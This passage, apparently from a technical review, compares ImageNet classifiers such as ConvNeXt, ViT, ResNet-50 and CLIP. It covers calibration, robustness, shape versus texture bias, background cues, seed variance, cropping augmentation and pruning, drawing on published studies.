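The explanation for ConvNeXt is less certain. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested another pair, a ConvNeXt-B with 86.2% accuracy and a ViT-B/16 with 81.8%, and found the opposite order, with an ECE of 0.094 for the ConvNeXt and 0.038 for the ViT. This ConvNeXt was underconfident. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one number chosen on held-out images, which changes its confidence but not its predicted labels. It lowered the ECE to 0.016 for the ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the ViT, reversing the order again.

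Minderer and colleagues had warned that general over- or underconfidence can come from training details such as label smoothing, which teaches a model to spread some probability over the wrong classes, and that it can hide more lasting differences between models. They recommend comparing ECEs both before and after temperature scaling. Hekler and colleagues, however, fitted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet images and found that scaling made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them.

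The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 48 right, and makes 40 with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 28 right. If each group has its own bin, the ECE is 0.10. If both share one bin, the overconfidence in the first group and the underconfidence in the second mostly cancel, and the ECE is 0.02. With many bins, each holds few images, so chance alone produces gaps that raise the ECE. In one set of models, Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models had a higher or a lower ECE depending on the number of bins.

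Calibration is mainly useful for choosing between models whose accuracies are close, as in the supervised pair here. Minderer and colleagues considered a system that can accept a model's label or reject it at a fixed cost, for example by sending a scan to a doctor. They compared a model whose error rate was 8 points lower with one whose ECE was 0.009 lower, and the more accurate model cost less to use at every rejection rate up to 70%. When one model's error rate was 0.03 lower and the other's ECE was 0.03 lower, the more accurate model was still better in most practical settings.

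### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence is useful. A model that is right on 72 of 100 images and gives every image a confidence of 0.72 has an ECE of 0, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 28 mistakes. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the model that always gives 0.72, and 0.62 for the first model in the worked example, which has an ECE of 0.06.

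*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones, for a range of ImageNet classifiers. Two ViT-B/16 models have the same architecture and pretraining data but different fine-tuning, so they need the same amount of computation. The one with 85.1% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.8651, and the one with 84.5% accuracy has an AUROC of 0.8783, so the more accurate model is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. ConvNeXt-B and the larger ViT-L/16 both have 85.8% accuracy, but their AUROCs are 0.8714 and 0.8837 respectively.

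Shin and Kim's main contribution is CANARY, a method for catching confident mistakes without retraining the model. It works on the vector that the network computes just before the class scores, which has 768 numbers in a ViT-B/16:

1. Using training images that the model classifies correctly, find the 512 directions along which these vectors vary most, and remove them. Most of what separates the classes lies in these directions, and the confidence already reflects it.
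2. For a new image, take what remains of its vector and measure the distance to the 100th nearest training image of the predicted class. A large distance means that the image is unusual for that class.
3. Convert the distance and the confidence into percentiles and combine them, with a weight tuned on the ordinary validation set.

Shin and Kim tested CANARY on five networks and 77 sets of altered or unusual images, 385 combinations in all. In 382 of them, it ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone, on a measure that corrects for differences in accuracy. The gains were small on average. The AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for the main ViT-B/16, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for EfficientNet-B4, whose confidence was the least informative. The ViT-B/16 model with the lower AUROC gained more than the other one (0.0042 against 0.0008). Shin and Kim acknowledge that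 CANARY can't catch a mistake when the image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

### New, synthetic and altered images

Vishniakov and colleagues also tested the four models on seven variants of ImageNet, including ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-C (blur, noise and other artificial damage), and ImageNet-Sketch (drawings). The supervised models did better on most of them, but the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, despite being 18 or 19 points behind on ImageNet. When trained by the same method, ViT and ConvNeXt had similar averages across the variants. All the variants use ImageNet's classes, and the supervised models had their final round of training on those classes. Vishniakov and colleagues think this probably explains much of the supervised models' lead.

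The remaining tests vary the task or the images in other ways. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Test | Supervised ConvNeXt | Supervised ViT | CLIP ConvNeXt | CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 85.5 | 85.5 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Transfer to 19 other datasets (VTAB) | 71.0 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Synthetic images (PUG-ImageNet) | 32.2 | 29.4 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Validation images at 3× zoom | 68.5 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 36.1 |
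| Crop shifted by 100 pixels | 83.2 | 82.6 | 61.8 | 62.2 |
| Input of 112×112 pixels | 78.1 | 69.5 | 51.5 | 39.1 |
| Input of 640×640 pixels | 81.5 | 74.5 | 18.9 | 51.9 |

VTAB is a collection of 19 datasets in three groups: natural photographs, specialised images and structured tasks. For each dataset, the researchers froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on the vectors it produces. The CLIP models tied for first place, although they were by far the worst on ImageNet. The two supervised models were level on ImageNet but 3.2 points apart on VTAB. Most of that gap came from natural photographs (87.1% for ConvNeXt and 84.2% for the other) and structured tasks (50.0% and 45.4%). They were within a point on specialised images.

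PUG-ImageNet, from *PUG* (2023), consists of photorealistic computer-generated images of ImageNet classes. Because software makes the images, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the object's pose, size or texture. ConvNeXt outperformed ViT on nearly all of the ten factors, under both training methods, and in six of the seven pairings across model sizes. Among supervised models, however, its lead shrinks as the models grow, from 4.7 points at the small size to 2.8 at base and 0.3 at large, and the largest ViT is 1.3 points ahead of the largest ConvNeXt. The study's statement that "ConvNeXt is better than ViT on synthetic data" is therefore a fair summary of the base models but not a general rule.

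Vishniakov and colleagues suggest that the CLIP models scored lower on PUG-ImageNet because they are less accurate on ImageNet. The results for their larger models are evidence against this. The largest CLIP ConvNeXt is 8.4 points less accurate than the largest supervised one on ImageNet (78.6% against 87.0%) but 7.6 points more accurate on PUG-ImageNet (43.2% against 35.6%).

The last four rows of the table show tests of invariance, meaning how well accuracy holds up when the image changes but its subject doesn't. Shifting the crop reduced accuracy only a little for every model. Zooming in reduced it much more, partly because at 3× zoom the input contains only the middle ninth of the usual view and may leave out most of the object. The supervised ConvNeXt was the most robust of the four on every test. The CLIP ConvNeXt has no such general advantage over the CLIP ViT. The two are 0.7 points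 apart at the normal input size, but the ViT leads by 33 points at 640 pixels and the ConvNeXt leads by 12 at 112 pixels.

### What the matching does not control

The supervised models were trained on millions of images with labels from a fixed list, and the CLIP models on 400 million images with captions. Because the training method changed along with the amount and kind of data, a difference between the two groups can't be attributed to the method alone. Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't control the number or quality of the training images because they used pretrained models. They say they didn't choose stronger CLIP models because OpenCLIP had few ConvNeXts, and most of those had no ViT that matched them in accuracy, training data and size.

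Training data can matter a great deal even when the training method stays the same. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on LAION were more robust to unusual shapes than those trained on OpenAI's collection, but less robust to unusual backgrounds and poses.

The comparison of ViT with ConvNeXt is cleaner, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The supervised ViT is DeiT III, which has its own training recipe, and recipes change the kinds of mistakes a network makes. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues showed this by training a ResNet-50 many times, changing only the random alterations applied to its training images. Stronger random colour changes made the network more robust to unusual colours and brightness, but more sensitive to pose. The 3.2-point gap on VTAB, for example, could therefore come from the recipe as easily as from the architecture.

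None of this matters much to someone choosing between these four models, since a downloaded model's training data and recipe are already fixed. Vishniakov and colleagues recommend the supervised ConvNeXt when the images will resemble ImageNet, and a CLIP model when they will be very different. Their tests strongly support the first recommendation. Support for the second comes mostly from VTAB, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. On PUG-ImageNet, it holds for the largest CLIP models but not for the base ones.

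## Texture, shape and background as cues

A classifier could label a photograph of a cat on a sofa correctly by using the cat's outline, its fur, its eyes and ears, or the sofa. These properties of the image are called cues. In ordinary photographs the cues usually point to the same class, so a correct label doesn't show which of them the classifier used. To find out, researchers make images in which the cues disagree, or remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

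### Cue-conflict images and shape bias

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, ran the best-known experiment with conflicting cues. They collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as elephant skin, from 16 everyday categories. They kept only images that all four CNNs they tested classified correctly.

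They then merged objects with textures by style transfer, which uses the filters of a trained CNN to compare pictures. The software adjusts the pixels of an image until the filters respond at each location much as they do to the cat photograph. At the same time, it adjusts them so that the same filters tend to respond together as for the elephant skin. Those statistics ignore position, so they capture the pattern of the skin but not the outline of the elephant. The resulting picture of a cat-shaped object with elephant skin is called a cue-conflict image.

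The researchers made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape category and texture category. They left out of the analysis the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, which leaves 1,200. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 category icons. For the CNNs, the researchers translated the 1,000 ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. They then computed

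shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is calculated only from answers that match the shape or texture category. Suppose a classifier gives the shape category for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture category for 360, and another category for 600. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 360) = 40%. A classifier with 24 shape answers, 36 texture answers and 1,140 others also has a shape bias of 40%.

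People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet, an early CNN. Most people classified the image of a cat with elephant skin as a cat, but ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant.

To test whether the CNN architecture causes this, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a copy of ImageNet in which every photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture no longer predicts the class in these images, but the outline mostly still does. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on the stylized copy, which raised its shape bias to 81%. The architecture stayed the same, and so did its multiply-adds. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images did not:

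| Training of the ResNet-50 | ImageNet top-1 | Corruption error on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.18% | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.72% | 73.8 |

The 81% is from the network in the second row, which is 16 points less accurate than the original. The table only partly supports Geirhos and colleagues' conclusion that a stronger shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. The shape-biased network was no more robust than the original on ImageNet-C, though it did better on nearly all of the other distortions they tried, but not on blurring. The gains in the table come from training on both kinds of image, and the greater variety of training images could explain them just as well as shape bias.

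### BagNet, a classifier that ignores arrangement

Brendel and Bethge (2019) showed, in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, that a CNN can do well on ImageNet without recognising whole shapes, so nothing in its training forces it to learn them. They replaced most of ResNet-50's 3×3 filters with 1×1 filters, so that each output of the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square patch of the image. The resulting network, BagNet, computes 1,000 class scores for every patch, averages them over all patches and applies the softmax. Because averaging discards the positions of the patches, an image of five loose wheels would give BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a real one.

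With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, BagNet reached 87.6% top-5 accuracy. With 17 by 17 it reached 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet, and Geirhos and colleagues report 70.0% for patches of 9 by 9. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 92.9%. BagNet often identifies the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for photographs.

BagNet achieves a respectable score without using overall shape, but ordinary CNNs don't necessarily work this way. Brendel and Bethge found that the resemblance depends on the network. When they scrambled images in a way that kept local patterns but destroyed the overall arrangement, VGG-16's top-5 accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also hid several parts of an image, separately and then together. In a patch classifier, the effects of hiding distant parts add up. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for parts more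 than 30 pixels apart, but much less so for deeper and more accurate networks.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the 2019 conclusion. They object to the cue-conflict test on three grounds:

- The transferred "texture" also carries colour and fragments of shape, such as contours.
- It covers the background as well as the object, so an image contains more of the texture class than of the shape class.
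- The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Independent evidence supports the objection about the background. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports a test of 86 networks on cue-conflict images with the texture removed from the background. Shape-bias scores rose consistently and substantially, although the shapes were the same. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues cut textures out along an object's silhouette and left the rest white, and the CNNs' texture bias was also less pronounced.

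Burgert and colleagues also argue that a conflict test measures which cue wins, which isn't the same as how much a classifier needs each cue. They therefore took 800 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and weakened one cue at a time:

1. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the image into a 3×3 grid of tiles and shuffled them.
2. To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
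3. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps edges.
4. To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. For each change, the table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of the accuracy on the original images:

| | Accuracy on originals | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Smoothed texture | Greyscale |
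|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 93.1% | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt | 93.4% | 93.8 | 60.6 | 91.0 | 96.1 |
| EfficientNet | 85.6% | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 92.9% | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT | 93.6% | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

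The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when its images lost texture, but only 28% after the 6×6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The other ResNet-50 has the same architecture and cost and is about 2 points less accurate on the original images, yet it kept more than twice as much of its accuracy after the shuffle. CLIP's results were the closest to people's on nearly every image change.

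The table's comparison between texture and local shape is uneven. By the study's measurements, the bilateral filter left about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. A stronger filter might have reduced the CNNs' accuracy more. The 800 photographs were also easy, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the highest confidence. On the full set of ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with smoothed texture and 24% after the 6×6 shuffle. Local shape still mattered more than texture in 88% of classes, but texture mattered more than it did on the easy images.

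The shuffle also disrupts any classifier that works from small patches. On an image 224 pixels wide, the tiles of a 6×6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so almost every 33-pixel patch that BagNet uses would contain a cut. The accuracy of a network that decides much as BagNet does should therefore collapse after this shuffle.

Several parts of the 2019 claim hold up. ImageNet-trained CNNs follow the texture label on cue-conflict images far more often than people do. They depend heavily on local evidence, and disturbing it harms the older ones' performance much more than people's. Geirhos and colleagues had concluded that the bias came from the training data and not from the CNN design, and the two ResNet-50s in the table fit that conclusion. But the description of this local evidence as mainly texture does not hold up. Part of the dispute is over the definition of texture. The 2019 definition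 allowed a texture to contain small shapes, so many bottles side by side counted as a "bottle texture", while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape.

The shape-bias score can also mislead because it is a ratio, which can rise when a model gets better at recognizing shape or when it gets worse at recognizing texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. On the original cue-conflict images, a set of ImageNet-trained CNNs gave the shape label 4% of the time and the texture label 21% of the time when all 1,000 classes were allowed. When only a preselected set of labels was allowed, the figures were 20% and 30%. Those averages imply a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second, for the same networks and images.

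People may have answered with the shape in cue-conflict images partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues, the participants' agreement was 0.73 for shapes and only 0.29 for textures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Kim and colleagues propose instead showing shape and texture in separate images and scoring each over all 1,000 classes, so a model can do well or badly on both.

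### Swapping the background

The background is a cue outside the object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built ImageNet-9, a test set that groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other images, using images of the same class in one version and of a random class in another. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between these versions. Both versions contain pasted objects, so the gap doesn't include the damage from cutting and pasting.

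Among five models trained on ImageNet, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. Two of the five were almost equally accurate on ImageNet:

| | ImageNet top-1 | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.2% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |

Each accuracy on ImageNet-9 has a standard error of 0.6 or 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain why one gap is twice as large as the other. ResNet-50's smaller gap doesn't mean that it ignores backgrounds. When the object was covered up, ResNet-50 named the right class from the background 17.8% of the time and EfficientNet-B0 11.9%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues found the same pattern more generally, with more accurate models getting more information from backgrounds but also being less easily misled by them.

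For 87.5% of objects, a search over backgrounds found at least one that made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst-case result, and such a search gives each model its own test set, so the result can't be used to compare models.

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, designed a test that is hard but the same for every classifier. The study used eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A pairing gives each kind of object a different kind of background, such as sea for trucks, so there are 40,320 possible pairings. Li split 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves with similar accuracies, used one half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy, and tested the other half on it.

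Results on the photographs used to find the hardest of 40,320 pairings will always overstate its difficulty. After a correction for this, the result was too uncertain to count, so Li repeated the test on 1,600 new photographs. Pasting alone also changes some classifiers' answers, so Li pasted each object back into its own photograph and excluded the six of 20 classifiers whose number of correct answers changed by more than 8 in 800.

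For the remaining 14 classifiers, average accuracy on the new photographs was 50.3% over random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest pairing, a drop of 6.6 points. The lower bound on the drop was 4.2 points. Most of the drop came from two combinations, airplanes on buildings, where accuracy fell 22.9 points, and trucks on the sea, where it fell 13.9. The rarity of these combinations can't be the whole reason, since 37% of COCO's airplane photographs also show a building. Accuracy on dogs hardly fell on any background, possibly because 118 ImageNet classes count as correct for a dog and only one for an airplane.

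The hardest combination of object and background lowered accuracy but barely changed which classifiers were better. Over all combinations, one classifier was reliably ahead of the other in 79 of the 91 pairs among the 14 classifiers. None of those leads reversed on the hardest combination, where the study counted a reversal only if the former leader fell reliably more than 2 points behind. Classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy also tended to lose less accuracy (the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the loss was −0.80). ImageNet accuracy was a good guide for ranking these models on this kind of image.

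ImageNet accuracy was a poorer guide to how much accuracy a given model loses. XCiT-S24, a transformer, and ReXNet-R 2.0x, a CNN, both score 82.6% on ImageNet, but on the new photographs XCiT-S24 lost 3.2 points and ReXNet-R lost 7.7. The intervals around these losses overlap (−0.3 to 6.6 and 4.0 to 11.4), so this pair alone is weak evidence, though the intervals on the first set of photographs were in the same order.

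### The boundary between duck and rabbit

Shape, texture and background tests all use images with one or two definite right answers. *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (Hu, DuTell and colleagues, 2026) instead examines where a classifier switches from one label to another as an image gradually changes. The idea comes from the old drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

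Researchers made 300 images with Stable Diffusion, which turns a text prompt into vectors of numbers and generates a picture from them. They mixed the vectors for "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions, from 30% to 70% rabbit. Nineteen people saw each image for half a second and chose duck or rabbit. For each of eight ImageNet classifiers, the researchers averaged the probabilities of ImageNet's two duck classes, did the same for its three rabbit classes, and divided the rabbit average by the sum of the two averages. They then simulated 19 participants per classifier by drawing random answers, with that result as the probability of "rabbit".

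They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers. Apart from a small allowance for lapses, the curve is

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α − b)))

where α is the proportion of rabbit in the mixture, b is the boundary at which both answers are equally likely, and β sets how sharply the answers change there. A boundary below 0.5 means that an even mixture usually counts as a rabbit. These are results at a middle setting for how closely the generator follows its prompt, with the slope of the curve at the boundary:

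| | Boundary | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | 6.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.455 | 8.54 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.432 | 8.16 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.419 | 7.92 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.415 | 7.89 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.402 | 8.30 |

All eight classifiers switched to "rabbit" earlier than people did, but the differences among the classifiers are less stable. The boundaries of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-B are 0.023 apart here but nearly the same at the next setting of the generator (0.435 and 0.434). When the researchers repeated the experiment with elephants and rabbits, people were again closer to the midpoint than the classifiers, but the classifiers' shifts were smaller.

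The midpoint of the mixture is a reference point, not a correct answer. The shift towards rabbit could come partly from the choice of classes, because ImageNet's two duck classes are drake and red-breasted merganser, and a generated duck may resemble neither. The method also ignores the other 995 classes, so it assigns a boundary between duck and rabbit even to a classifier whose first choice is one of those. Hu and colleagues leave open whether the classifiers differ from people because of their training or because of peculiarities of the generated images.

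The slopes are even harder to compare, because the simulated answers depend on the classifier's confidence. Temperature scaling, for example, would flatten an overconfident model's curve. A classifier may therefore have a steeper slope only because it is more confident, not because it is better at telling ducks from rabbits.

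## One architecture trained or compressed in different ways

A CNN and a ViT differ in both architecture and weights. To find out how much the weights alone matter, researchers keep one architecture and train it in different ways or compress it. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T is the training procedure and N is noise from random choices. They point out that most papers on a new architecture compare it with older published scores, which may come from weaker training. A gain that seems to come from the architecture can then be partly due to training or noise.

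### The random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the images in random order. A starting number called the seed fixes these choices. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet with identical settings apart from the seed. They also took BiT, a larger ResNet pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times from the same pretrained weights. They tested all 80 networks on ImageNet-C at its strongest level of damage and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across networks in brackets:

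| Test images | 50 ResNet-50s | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50s varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary validation images. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which models did best on the damaged images, since the correlations were weak and every 95% interval included zero. On ObjectNet and on images with changed brightness, the spread in accuracy was only two or three times as large as on the validation set.

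D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. Which model it returns then depends on small arbitrary choices. They illustrate this with an epidemic, in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both for β = 0.3 and D = 10 and for β = 0.4 and D = 5, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second. Similarly, models with the same ImageNet accuracy can differ in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

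On average, two of the ResNet-50s gave different labels to 16% of the validation images and 51% of the ObjectNet images. The 16% is higher than the 8.5% that Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found for two trainings of a ResNet-50 because it also counts images to which both networks gave different wrong labels.

Training with a different random seed can raise a network's test accuracy without making the network better. Wightman and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with 100 seeds and got accuracies from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. That range of about half a point is as large as many published improvements, but the seed with the highest validation accuracy was not the best on ImageNetV2. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) argues that such differences come mostly from the limited number of test images, and that the networks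 would be about equally accurate on an unlimited supply of similar images.

D'Amour and colleagues checked whether the accuracies of 50 networks trained with different random seeds varied more than they would if errors fell on the networks at random. The variation on ImageNet was typical of chance (p = 0.20), but the variation on ObjectNet was larger (p = 0.002). Choosing the best of many seeds by ImageNet accuracy therefore probably gains very little on similar photographs, but the same networks can differ systematically on unfamiliar ones.

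D'Amour and colleagues tested ten eye-scan networks that differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning. The networks had similar calibration on the four camera types in their training data. On a fifth type, two of them had clearly different calibration, though this test had only 287 images. For some properties, the spread across seeds is far larger. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured certified robustness, the share of inputs for which software can prove that no small change alters the label. Across ten seeds, the best and worst networks were 83 points apart.

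### Random cropping and the barn spider

Augmentation means altering the training images at random, so that the network rarely sees the same image twice. The most common kind, random resized crop, cuts a rectangle out of the image and stretches it to the input size. In the standard setting, the rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the image. Raising the minimum makes the cropping milder, and a minimum of 100% means no cropping.

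Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, trained ResNet-50s on random crops, varying the minimum crop area from 100% to 8% of the image. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Each class has 50 validation images, so a 22-point drop means 11 more images were misclassified. The results are averaged over 20 networks at each setting, so the drops are unlikely to be due to the random seed.

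These are extreme cases. In a statistical test at the 95% level, Balestriero and colleagues found that cropping failed to raise accuracy for 4.5% of classes in ResNet-50, 1.0% in a small ViT and 0.1% in ConvNeXt-Tiny. The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (*Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, 2021) compared random cropping with a fixed central crop. Accuracy on "barn spider" fell in 80% of their comparisons, by 7.7 points on average, while accuracy on "cassette player" fell by 22 points.

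Balestriero and colleagues saw the same pattern with weight decay as with cropping, although weight decay only pulls weights towards zero during training and does not depend on the content of images. Weight decay failed to help 30% of classes in ResNet-50. Researchers normally set both by average accuracy, which hides the classes that would do better with another setting. Using the best cropping limit for each class would raise average accuracy from 77.14% to 79.37%. That estimate is somewhat too high, because the best limits were chosen on the same validation images used to measure accuracy.

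*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) showed that much of the damage from cropping comes from the labels. The researchers rescored the networks with ReaL, a revised set of labels in which human annotators could accept several classes for one image. The 50 classes that cropping hurt most lost 5 points on the original labels but only 1 point on ReaL. 83 classes lost more than 4 points on the original labels, compared with 37 on ReaL. Accuracy on barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% on the original labels, but on ReaL it was highest with the strongest cropping. Most of the spider photographs that the networks seemed to start getting wrong must therefore have had another acceptable label.

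The remaining losses are harder to explain away. Kirichenko and colleagues looked at the classes that cropping affected most, leaving out animals because their labels are especially unreliable, and sorted the confusions behind the losses:

- 53% were between similar things, such as a frying pan and a wok.
- 21% were between things that often appear together, such as an academic gown and a mortarboard.
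- 16% were between classes that are nearly the same, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".
- 10% were between unrelated things, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

Cropping can cause real mistakes by making the training images of two classes overlap. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car", so the network learns to answer "car" for photographs of wheels. This explains why an obvious remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues had turned cropping off for the classes it hurt, which in this example means "wheel", and those classes did not recover. The misleading crops come from "car". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore weakened cropping for the 50 classes whose names the network had begun to give wrongly more often:

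| Cropping used to train the ResNet-50 | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class (limit of 8%) | 76.79% | 53.93% |
| Mild for every class (limit of 60%) | 74.65% | 59.11% |
| Off for the classes that it hurts | 76.11% | 43.02% |
| Weaker for the 50 classes given wrongly more often | 76.68% | 56.34% |

The approach in the last row recovers almost half of the loss while lowering average accuracy by a tenth of a point. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes using the same validation images they used to score the result, so the gain may be smaller on new photographs.

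### What pruning removes

Pruning sets part of a network's weights to zero, and quantization stores the weights with fewer bits. Both are meant to reduce a network's size and computation while keeping its accuracy. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) studied what else changes in a network when compression hardly changes its accuracy. They trained 30 ResNet-50s without pruning and another 30 at each of four pruning levels, gradually removing the weights closest to zero during training.

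To find the affected classes, they took each network's accuracy on a class and subtracted its overall accuracy. They then tested whether the 30 pruned networks differed from the 30 unpruned ones by more than chance. To find the affected images, they compared votes:

1. Take the label that the 30 unpruned networks give an image most often.
2. Take the label that the 30 pruned networks give it most often.
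3. If the labels differ, the image is a "pruning-identified exemplar".

The method doesn't use the true label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

| Compression of ResNet-50 | Top-1 accuracy | Classes affected | Images identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
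| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| Weights rounded to 16 bits | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Removing half of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, but for 170 classes the change in accuracy was clearly larger or smaller than the average. Some of these classes gained relative to the average class, but the others lost much more on average than these gained, so a few classes accounted for most of the drop.

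The 16-bit row is a useful measure of noise. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 should change almost nothing, and it lowered accuracy by only 0.03 points, but it still produced 58 affected classes and 2,019 affected images. A test at the 5% level on 1,000 classes flags about 50 by chance. Hooker and colleagues also trained a separate group of networks for each kind of compression, and two groups of 30 networks will often favour different labels on images with close votes. The image counts at 30% and 50% pruning are therefore about what retraining alone would give, and only the counts at 70% and 90% are clear evidence of damage. The number of affected classes is already well above the noise at 50% pruning.

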